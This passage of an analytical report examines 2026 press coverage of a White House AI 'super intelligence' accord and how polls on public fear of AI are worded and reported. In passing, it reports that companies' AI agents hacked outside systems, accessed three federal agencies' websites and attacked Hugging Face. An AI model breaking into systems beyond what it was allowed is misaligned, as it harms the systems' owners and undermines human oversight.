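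Reuters and Mascellino each covered a side of the accord that the other left out. Reuters mentioned the outside auditors but not the board committee or the internal checking team, so its readers couldn't tell how the scheme was meant to work. Mascellino didn't mention money or votes. Reuters reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company at the lunch, and that he and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cited a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and noted that Republicans could lose votes over data centres in November. Both sets of facts matter in judging whether self-policing will work, since a careful system of audits may still fail if nobody outside wants to enforce it.

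Neither article quoted an independent safety researcher, a trade unionist or anyone living near a data centre. Nor did the Associated Press version or Basu's (2026) analysis for Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Reuters article represented the public only with percentages. AFP counted two women among the 31 guests: Trump's chief of staff and the head of the chipmaker AMD.

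Most of the scepticism that readers got about the accord came from Amodei, whose company it was meant to restrain. Basu reported that he signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to Stanciuc, a chief executive who attended said that Amodei had also raised safety concerns during the talks.

The morning programmes were blunter. On ABC's *Good Morning America*, George Stephanopoulos said Trump had downplayed the risks "despite warnings that AI poses a threat to humanity". Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, a column for NewsBusters, cited this as an example of the media treating such claims as certain. But Stephanopoulos had reported that there were warnings, which nobody disputes. Houck has a stronger case against the contrast Stephanopoulos chose, because the president's words would have sounded less careless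 if he had compared them with the terms of the accord.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title. Safety was one of three aims at the Seoul summit, and the word did not appear in the titles of the Paris or New Delhi summits. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In the United States, officials had begun to talk this way before Trump returned to office. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) recalled attending the "first-ever Global Summit on AI Safety" and presenting a vision of AI that serves the public interest. She then used this as a reason for the US to build more data centres and power stations. At the summit itself, in 2023, she had widened the list of dangers.

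Reporters have to use a meeting's official name, but they kept writing about safety when the name left it out. In Paris, Vance made the absence of safety the focus of coverage. Before the White House lunch, ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) used the phrase "dire warnings" in its headline, and CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House* (2026) referred to a "growing debate over safety guardrails". The accord's title also omits "safety", but the headlines on the Reuters report and Mascellino's article both added the word.

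Trump's new term for AI is more confusing than the old one. On the day of the lunch, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because, he told reporters, "it's not artificial". *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, points out that the term in the accord's title therefore means AI in general, not a machine that far surpasses people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A headline about a "super intelligence accord" could make readers think that six companies had agreed on how to control such a machine, or that they already had one.

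The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump was inaugurating "the Era of Super Intelligence". The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes super intelligence both as something the country is in a race "for" and as something federal scientists are already "using". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the government adopted the name before deciding what it meant. Most headline writers distanced themselves from the term by putting it in quotation marks. Compton's headline put "Super Intelligence" in quotation marks but left them off "SI accord".

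### How much the host controls

Summit news may mostly reflect the host's press operation rather than editors' choices, and the White House lunch is good evidence for this. Trump published the seating chart and the accord on his own social network. He then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. Reporters had no text to read at first, so they had to rely on his description of the accord. In all three agencies' opening sentences, Trump is the subject and the news is something he said.

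But each agency ended that sentence with a fact that Trump would probably have left out. The Associated Press said that top AI executives had called for caution, AFP said that Congress was demanding stronger oversight, and Reuters said that concerns about safety and data centres were growing.

Reporters also had sources the White House didn't control. *Trump, Johnson and tech CEOs to meet on AI Sept. 29* (Curi, 2026) broke the news of the meeting for Axios five days early and linked the meeting to the pressure for regulation. Axios later obtained the guest list. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu covered that report and the accord in the same article, which made "police yourselves" look like a much larger request.

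Paris and New Delhi fit the objection less well, since both hosts had large press operations and still lost many of the headlines. Those headlines went to a quarrel, a robot dog and an awkward photograph, all of which suit editors' long-standing taste for conflict and embarrassment. In Paris, though, editors who passed over Macron's announcement for Vance's speech were still choosing between politicians from two governments, and people without an official platform had about as little chance of being heard as before.

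Editors' preference for leaders' public remarks can also push agreements between governments further down a news report. The week before the lunch, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, the US and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. This was closer to the purpose of the Bletchley summit than anything else in the Associated Press report, but it appeared in the last paragraph, mainly as background to Trump's remark that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the US was ahead.

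The host did not choose the subject in September 2026 either. Trump spent much of the day promoting a government chatbot and a new word, but he still had to talk about safety because the companies kept admitting to break-ins by their AI agents. OpenAI had disclosed just the weekend before the lunch that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies.

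## What a poll on fear of AI measures

In September 2026, at least five polling organisations asked Americans about the danger from AI. Headline writers often described the answers as fear, but the questions behind those headlines didn't ask whether people were afraid. Respondents had said that they were concerned, or that they thought a risk was moderate, and people can give either answer without feeling afraid.

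### Five meanings of "fear"

Polls on fear of AI most often measure concern, meaning any worry people report when asked, even if it is mild or rarely on their minds. In the March 2026 survey in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults answered "very" and 42% "somewhat" when asked "How concerned are you about AI". Some of this concern seems to be for other people, since 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

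Other questions measure how likely people think an outcome is, which is a belief and not a feeling. Android Central reported a poll from late 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". But 60% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would help with problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% gave both answers.

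People don't always worry about the dangers they think are likely. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 people about nine ways humanity might end. Of those polled, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because many believers don't dread it. For AI the two figures were almost equal, at 44% and 46%.

A few questions ask about emotion. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life "makes you feel". Half the respondents felt more concerned than excited, 10% felt more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Fear wasn't one of the options, so a terrified person and a slightly uneasy one would probably have given the same answer.

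Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks, when people are not prompted. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. About 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, so roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction listed it, hardly more than among voters in general. "Don't care" overstates this, because voters could list only two issues and may have chosen rent and medical bills. Jain's explanation was that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives.

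Finally, pollsters sometimes ask what people want done. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 57% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. People may support a pause to give lawmakers time to catch up rather than out of fear, and a frightened person may oppose one because China might not stop.

A single person can mix several of these. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Theusch also brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land."

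### The polls of September and October 2026

Politico commissioned the first of these polls from Public First, a London firm. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, with almost the same title as the March release. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) published the results on 8 October.

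| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico | What should happen next | AI is "good enough", so pause 48%; continue, for the benefits 31% |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| CBS News | Pace of development | Slow it down, but don't stop it |
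| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which is more concerning | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents doing so 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US companies should do | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
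| AP-NORC | Pace of development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Quinnipiac's 73% (38% very and 35% somewhat concerned) could include people who fear human misuse of AI as well as people who fear that machines will escape human control, though readers can easily misread it as the share of Americans with the second fear. The question didn't specify who would be directing the "future AI systems", so someone who imagines a terrorist using AI to design a virus could answer "very concerned", and so could someone who imagines rogue agents. When Quinnipiac made people choose between the two dangers, clearly more people chose misuse by humans.

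CBS News found that most Americans worry about autonomous AI, even though only a third chose it when a poll made them pick one of the two dangers. People who worry about both can say so when a pollster asks about each one separately.

The polls' results on policy also differ because the polls offered different options. Politico's respondents could choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, and only 30% wanted to stop. Many of the Politico respondents who chose a pause might therefore have chosen a slowdown if offered one. CBS News reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. Politico's options also included reasons (reduced risk for a pause, large benefits for continuing), so no option gave the reason of a person who wanted to continue only to beat China.

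Whether Democrats and Republicans agree also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and equal shares of each group answered "almost certain". In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI development was too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". A reporter could use that month's polls to write about either bipartisan alarm or a 24-point partisan divide.

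### "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI"

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published on the technology site Futurism, reported the Politico poll's figures accurately and added that 22% saw a very small risk or none. But the majority in its headline had judged the size of a risk, and the figures don't measure how they felt about it.

The 63% majority also depends on people who called the risk moderate, the mildest answer that Landymore counted. Without their 26 points, the total falls to 37%. "Moderate" has no agreed size, so one respondent may have meant a 1% chance and another 30%. Landymore also reports that 17% were almost certain that AI "could wipe us all out". That answer is ambiguous too, because a person can be sure that something could happen and still think it improbable, as most airline passengers do about a crash.

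Some answers may mean very little. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI Impacts, a research group that compared surveys from around that time, found that 6% to 22% of people agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. It suggested that the share of people who will agree to almost anything may be relatively high in surveys about AI.

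The word "terrified" has some justification. Anyone who takes a significant risk of human extinction seriously has good reason to be frightened, and 48% wanted to pause a technology that many of them use. But in The Argument's poll three months earlier, most people who expected extinction didn't put AI among their top two issues. The events of September may have changed that, but Politico's figures on risk can't show whether they did. The figures also can't show that people felt differently before, as the word "now" implies.

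Other headlines on the same poll were more accurate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact figure, and "fear" can mean no more than "suspect", as in "I fear it will rain", but many readers will take it to mean an emotion. The Express Tribune's "see risk" matches what people told the pollsters and takes up no more space. Two weeks later, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also used "fear", where Quinnipiac's result was "concerned".

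### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters often explain a subject before asking about it, and the explanation can suggest an answer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked about government experts testing advanced models before release, and mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before giving any arguments. The tests would look for these dangers, so mentioning them is relevant, but it also makes people think of them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts feared AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and then that other experts thought such concerns exaggerated.

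The best way to test a question's introduction is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the question. YouGov did this in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development.

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 57% | 22% |
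| The letter and its warning of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, then its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tested. But each version went to only about 333 people, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out one of several points. Earlier that month, YouGov had put the version with the warning to a much larger sample, and 69% had supported a pause. The same wording produced results 8 points apart, a larger gap than any between the three versions. The letter was more recent news during the first survey, and the two surveys differed in their other questions and in whom they sampled.

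YouGov also changed the order of the questions. In the earlier survey, people read about AI surpassing human intelligence and about the letter's "profound risks" before they said whether they were concerned about AI ending humanity. In the second survey, they were first asked about human extinction in general, and they could call extinction by AI "impossible". In both surveys, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. But only 43% were concerned about human extinction when the question named no cause, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. This is illogical, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end. Naming a cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine.

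The answer options can affect a poll's results more than the introduction to the question. In a Public First survey reviewed by AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI down, 11% wanted to speed it up, and 39% wanted to keep about the same pace. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 82% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. Those two answers account for 90%, so at most 10% can have chosen a middle answer. AP-NORC's 2026 poll offered "about right" as an answer, and 64% still said development was too fast, which makes its figure more convincing.

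Offering a middle answer can also reduce one side's share more than the other's. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. It let people say that the good and bad would be equal, and 32% did, while 42% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. Quinnipiac offered only "more good than harm" and "more harm than good" that March, and got 34% and 55%. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives rather than the country, so the middle answer may explain only part of the difference between the two polls.

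Forced-choice questions give people who reject both options no easy way to say so. When Quinnipiac asked whether people or autonomous agents were the greater worry, only 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Yet 25% had said they weren't concerned about human survival. So at least 11% of respondents must have been unconcerned about survival but still picked one of the two dangers, though some of them may have been thinking of lesser harms.

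Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, which can bias the results of agree-or-disagree questions. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% agreed with both. That is a sensible view, so it doesn't prove bias, but a reporter who saw only the first result would get a much gloomier impression. Pollsters can check for agreement bias by giving half of the sample the opposite statement.

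Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and when it published the 2023 poll, its director said the data showed that Americans wanted policymakers to step in. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The group's interest doesn't make the result wrong, and a year later 77% of respondents in a poll by Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign on AI, wanted companies to stop or slow down. News organisations also have an interest in frightening results, which get more readers than dull ones.

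### Quinnipiac in March and September

The 73% can't show whether Americans had become more worried about human survival, because Quinnipiac didn't ask that question in March. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported on a different question from a 2023 Quinnipiac poll, in which 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. The 54% and the 73% don't show a 19-point rise, because respondents were making a prediction in the first poll and reporting concern in the second. The 73% also doesn't show that worry had fallen since March, because the 80% in that poll were concerned about AI in general.

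Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's margin was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The fall of 2 points is well within that margin, but the rise of 11 points in the year before is far outside it. Most of the souring therefore happened before the agents attacked Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned.

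This is good evidence that September's coverage didn't turn people against AI in general, but weaker evidence that it frightened nobody. People considering their day-to-day lives probably think of chatbots, bosses and homework. The question also doesn't measure how strong a worry is, so someone who expected slightly more harm than good in March and the end of the world in September would have given the same answer both times.

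### Checking a poll

Most pollsters publish the full questions and answers, and a few minutes with them will usually show whether a headline is fair.

1. Compare the headline's verb with the question's. The Associated Press report in Fortune described the AP-NORC finding on pace by writing that only about half of Republicans "share that worry", although those Republicans had said only that AI was developing too fast.
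2. Take away the mildest answer in the total. Quinnipiac's 73% drops to 38% without "somewhat concerned". Its finding that 91% thought guardrails important is sturdier, because 74% thought them very important.
3. Look for answers that are missing, such as "about right", "neither" or "don't know".
4. See whether the question mentions a cost. People can call guardrails important without giving anything up. Quinnipiac also asked about requiring independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. When it set safety against staying at the forefront of innovation, 81% chose safety and 14% innovation, as International Business Times reported.
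5. Before believing that opinion has changed, find an earlier poll by the same organisation with the same wording. If both have about the same margin of error, the change should be at least 1.4 times that margin.
6. Find out how the pollster chose the sample. AP-NORC draws its respondents at random from a panel that is itself a random sample of households, whereas YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, whose answers it weights to match the population.
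7. Don't treat the margin of error as a measure of quality. Politico's poll had a margin of 2.2 points and AP-NORC's had 2.9, although AP-NORC questioned more people. The smaller margin is what the formula for a simple random sample gives, so it apparently leaves out the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. No margin of error covers a leading question, and the margins for Republicans, Democrats or people under 30 are always wider than the one for the whole sample.

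## Which fears rank highest, where and since when

People worry more about AI's effects on misinformation, privacy and jobs than about extinction. South Koreans and Indians are much less worried about AI than Americans are. Americans became much more worried in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and several surveys show worry dipping after 2023 and rising again in 2025 or 2026. Pollsters can show such changes only by repeating the same question, and Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, says comparable survey data on AI is rare.

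### The United States since 2021

Americans' concern about AI in daily life jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, and in December 2022, about two weeks after the release, 38% were. By the summer of 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question defined AI and used slightly different wording, but the big jump came after December 2022.

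Pew's data can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation for the jump, from the effect of two warnings that people read about in the same months, because Pew didn't ask the question in between. The warnings were the open letter calling for a pause and the executives' one-sentence statement about extinction.

Other series began in 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey on whether AI does more harm or more good. YouGov (2023) asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and has since repeated the question several times. YouGov and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) have also repeatedly asked workers about their own jobs.

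| Series | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% (May) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (March–April) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% (March) |
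| YouGov: workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI | 35% | 35% | 36% (March–April) |

Concern about extinction was lowest at the end of 2024, when MarketingProfs reported a YouGov figure of 36%. It later rose to 45%, an increase well outside the margin of error for the difference, which is about 5.5 points. Most of the increase came between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

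The Gallup figure rose by 8 points in the year to May 2026, while Pew's hardly moved. Both can be right, because someone who already felt more concerned than excited in 2025 could decide in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, which would change only their answer to Gallup. The two series on workers' own jobs are harder to reconcile. Quinnipiac found a rise of 9 points and YouGov found almost none. Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers and asks about jobs becoming "obsolete", while YouGov uses an online panel of volunteers and also asks about shorter hours.

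Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61% between February–March and June–July, one of the largest changes of 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the survey, in which mostly the same people answered the same questions in both rounds. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Many people changed their answers to that question (the correlation between the two rounds was 0.64), but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

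All the readings in the table come from before September 2026, so they can't show whether that month's warnings frightened people.

### Britain and the rest of the world

In Britain, worry was flat at first and then rose sharply. The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The share who agreed that AI will benefit them barely changed between November 2023 and 2026 (38% to 36%), but the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 27%, mainly because fewer people were neutral. The survey's definition of AI changed slightly over the period, for instance by adding self-driving vehicles, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the rise.

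International surveys find that concern about AI varies widely between countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

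In September 2026, two surveys of 37 countries appeared within a week of each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that Pew found growing concern in some places. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that Gallup found more optimism than concern, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. These headlines are compatible, because people can feel positive about AI overall and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' fifth annual survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

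Commentators often contrast wary English-speaking countries with hopeful Asian ones. Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2025 supported this with data from a 2024 Ipsos survey. In the survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. The Pew figures support the contrast less clearly, because Italians and Greeks were about as concerned as Australians.

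National income is one possible explanation. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people there were also more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries. Richer countries have more office jobs that AI can do, while people in countries with few doctors may have more to gain from an AI that gives medical advice. But in 2025 concern was lowest in South Korea, a rich country, and among the highest in Brazil, a middle-income one.

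Another explanation is culture, including films such as *The Terminator* and the tone of the news. Piper and Pearman found AI articles much less negative in China and India than in North America, which fits this explanation, although journalists may be reflecting their readers' mood rather than shaping it. South Koreans might also trust new technology because electronics helped make their country rich, but the surveys don't test that.

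The data can't show which explanation is right. Rich and poor countries differ in age, politics and press freedom, among other things, and a few dozen national averages are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Translation may also matter, since the word for "concerned" can be stronger in one language than another. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach wealthier and more urban people, who may be more hopeful about AI than the rest of the population.

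### The ranking of fears

YouGov's spring 2026 survey covers most of the common fears about AI in one questionnaire. YouGov (2026) showed each person 10 possible effects of AI, picked at random from a main list of 15, and later asked everyone about the end of the human race.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
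| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 47% | 78% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Help for criminals | 39% | 69% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Misinformation ranks first and extinction last, but the order in between is less certain. About 730 people saw each item on the main list, so gaps of a few points may be chance, and jobs rank above propaganda when the "somewhat concerned" are included. "Less human oversight" is a poor measure of the fear that machines will escape control, because it also covers cases such as a bank letting software decide who gets a loan.

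Jobs rank higher when pollsters ask what people expect. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% thought AI would mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's, 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Far fewer workers are concerned about their own jobs, perhaps because few people have seen anyone lose work to AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 74% said neither they nor anyone they knew had.

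The order was different in the Annenberg survey, which covered AI's effects on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents most often expected a negative effect on privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online information (51%). Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. When the Office for National Statistics asked people in Britain how AI could harm their own lives, the most common answers were difficulty in telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%).

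Extinction probably ranks low because fewer people believe it will happen, not because they consider it less serious than deepfakes. Far more people also report concern when the question describes a milder outcome. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, which could include dangers that pass or that don't kill everyone.

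### What comes to mind without a prompt

All the figures in that ranking came from people whom a pollster had just asked about AI. AI is much less prominent among voters' concerns overall. Jain reported that only 6% of US voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues.

The Office for National Statistics asks Britons which issues are important for the country and lets them choose several. In June 2026 people most often chose the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%). AI wasn't among the eight most common issues in the agency's summary, but employment was, at 54%, up from 31% two years earlier. Some of that rise could reflect worry about AI. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten people in the UK thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. But the agency doesn't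 ask why people choose employment, and they may be thinking of redundancies unrelated to AI.

During the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 50% of Britons thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society when considering AI, while 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, despite the front pages about the summit.

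People who think about human extinction tend to expect something other than AI to cause it. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, all of which have been in the news for much longer than AI.

### Age, sex and party

Attitudes toward AI have worsened most among young Americans. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The national figure has been flat since 2023 partly because these changes offset each other. Gallup also found that the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

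Which age group is most worried depends on the question. Americans over 65 were the most worried in Pew's 2026 survey, at 59%, but in Annenberg's only 30% of them expected AI to harm the country, compared with 47% of people under 30. Older people may dislike AI in their daily lives without expecting it to harm the country. In Britain, age made no difference to whether people saw more risks than benefits, but 47% of those aged 16 to 29 thought AI would benefit them, compared with 16% of those over 70.

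Women are more negative about AI than men in both the United States and Britain. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, 27% of American women and 19% of men said advances in AI made them feel scared. In Britain, 42% of women and 34% of men saw more risks than benefits. But British men were just as likely as women to report each of the possible harms to their own lives, and more likely to think that AI could raise their income or improve their job prospects. The British gap therefore seems to come from men expecting more benefits.

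Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, until the two drew level in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. A year later, Roser reports, the figures were 49% and 56%. President Trump's "hoax" posts can't have started this split, because Pew finished its survey in June 2026, more than two months before he posted them.

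Liberals and conservatives are more divided on extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. The figures are three years apart, so they don't show how much of the rise among liberals came before that September's warnings.

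### Do people who use AI fear it less?

People who often use AI have a better opinion of it overall. The Annenberg survey counted Americans as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
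| Accuracy of online information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

How much people use AI makes practically no difference to their fears about jobs and privacy. Heavy users are more hopeful about the country because they see more benefits in AI. In the spring, 72% of them expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

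Indirect evidence suggests the opposite for fear of extinction. In late 2024, MarketingProfs reported that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it, compared with 36% of everyone. People who have seen what AI can do may find it easier to believe that it could become dangerous. But people who say they know a lot about AI aren't necessarily heavy users, so these figures don't show whether using AI makes people more or less afraid of extinction.

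People who dislike a technology tend to avoid it, so the figures don't show that using AI makes anyone more favourable to it. Between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share who were negative about its effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while opinion overall hardly changed. Some critics may have stopped using AI, which would produce this pattern, but the changes within each group are small enough to be chance.

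Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the users' optimism either. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for respondents overall. Both scores are about what people would get by guessing.

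## The gap between experts and the public

Daily users of AI do no better than other people on a quiz about it, so comparing users with non-users can't show whether knowledge makes people less afraid. Comparing the public with people who study or build AI is a better test. In most surveys these experts are more hopeful than the public, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question and on who counts as an expert. On at least one important question, the experts expect more harm than the public does, so the surveys don't clearly show that the public is afraid because it is ignorant.

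### Pew's comparison

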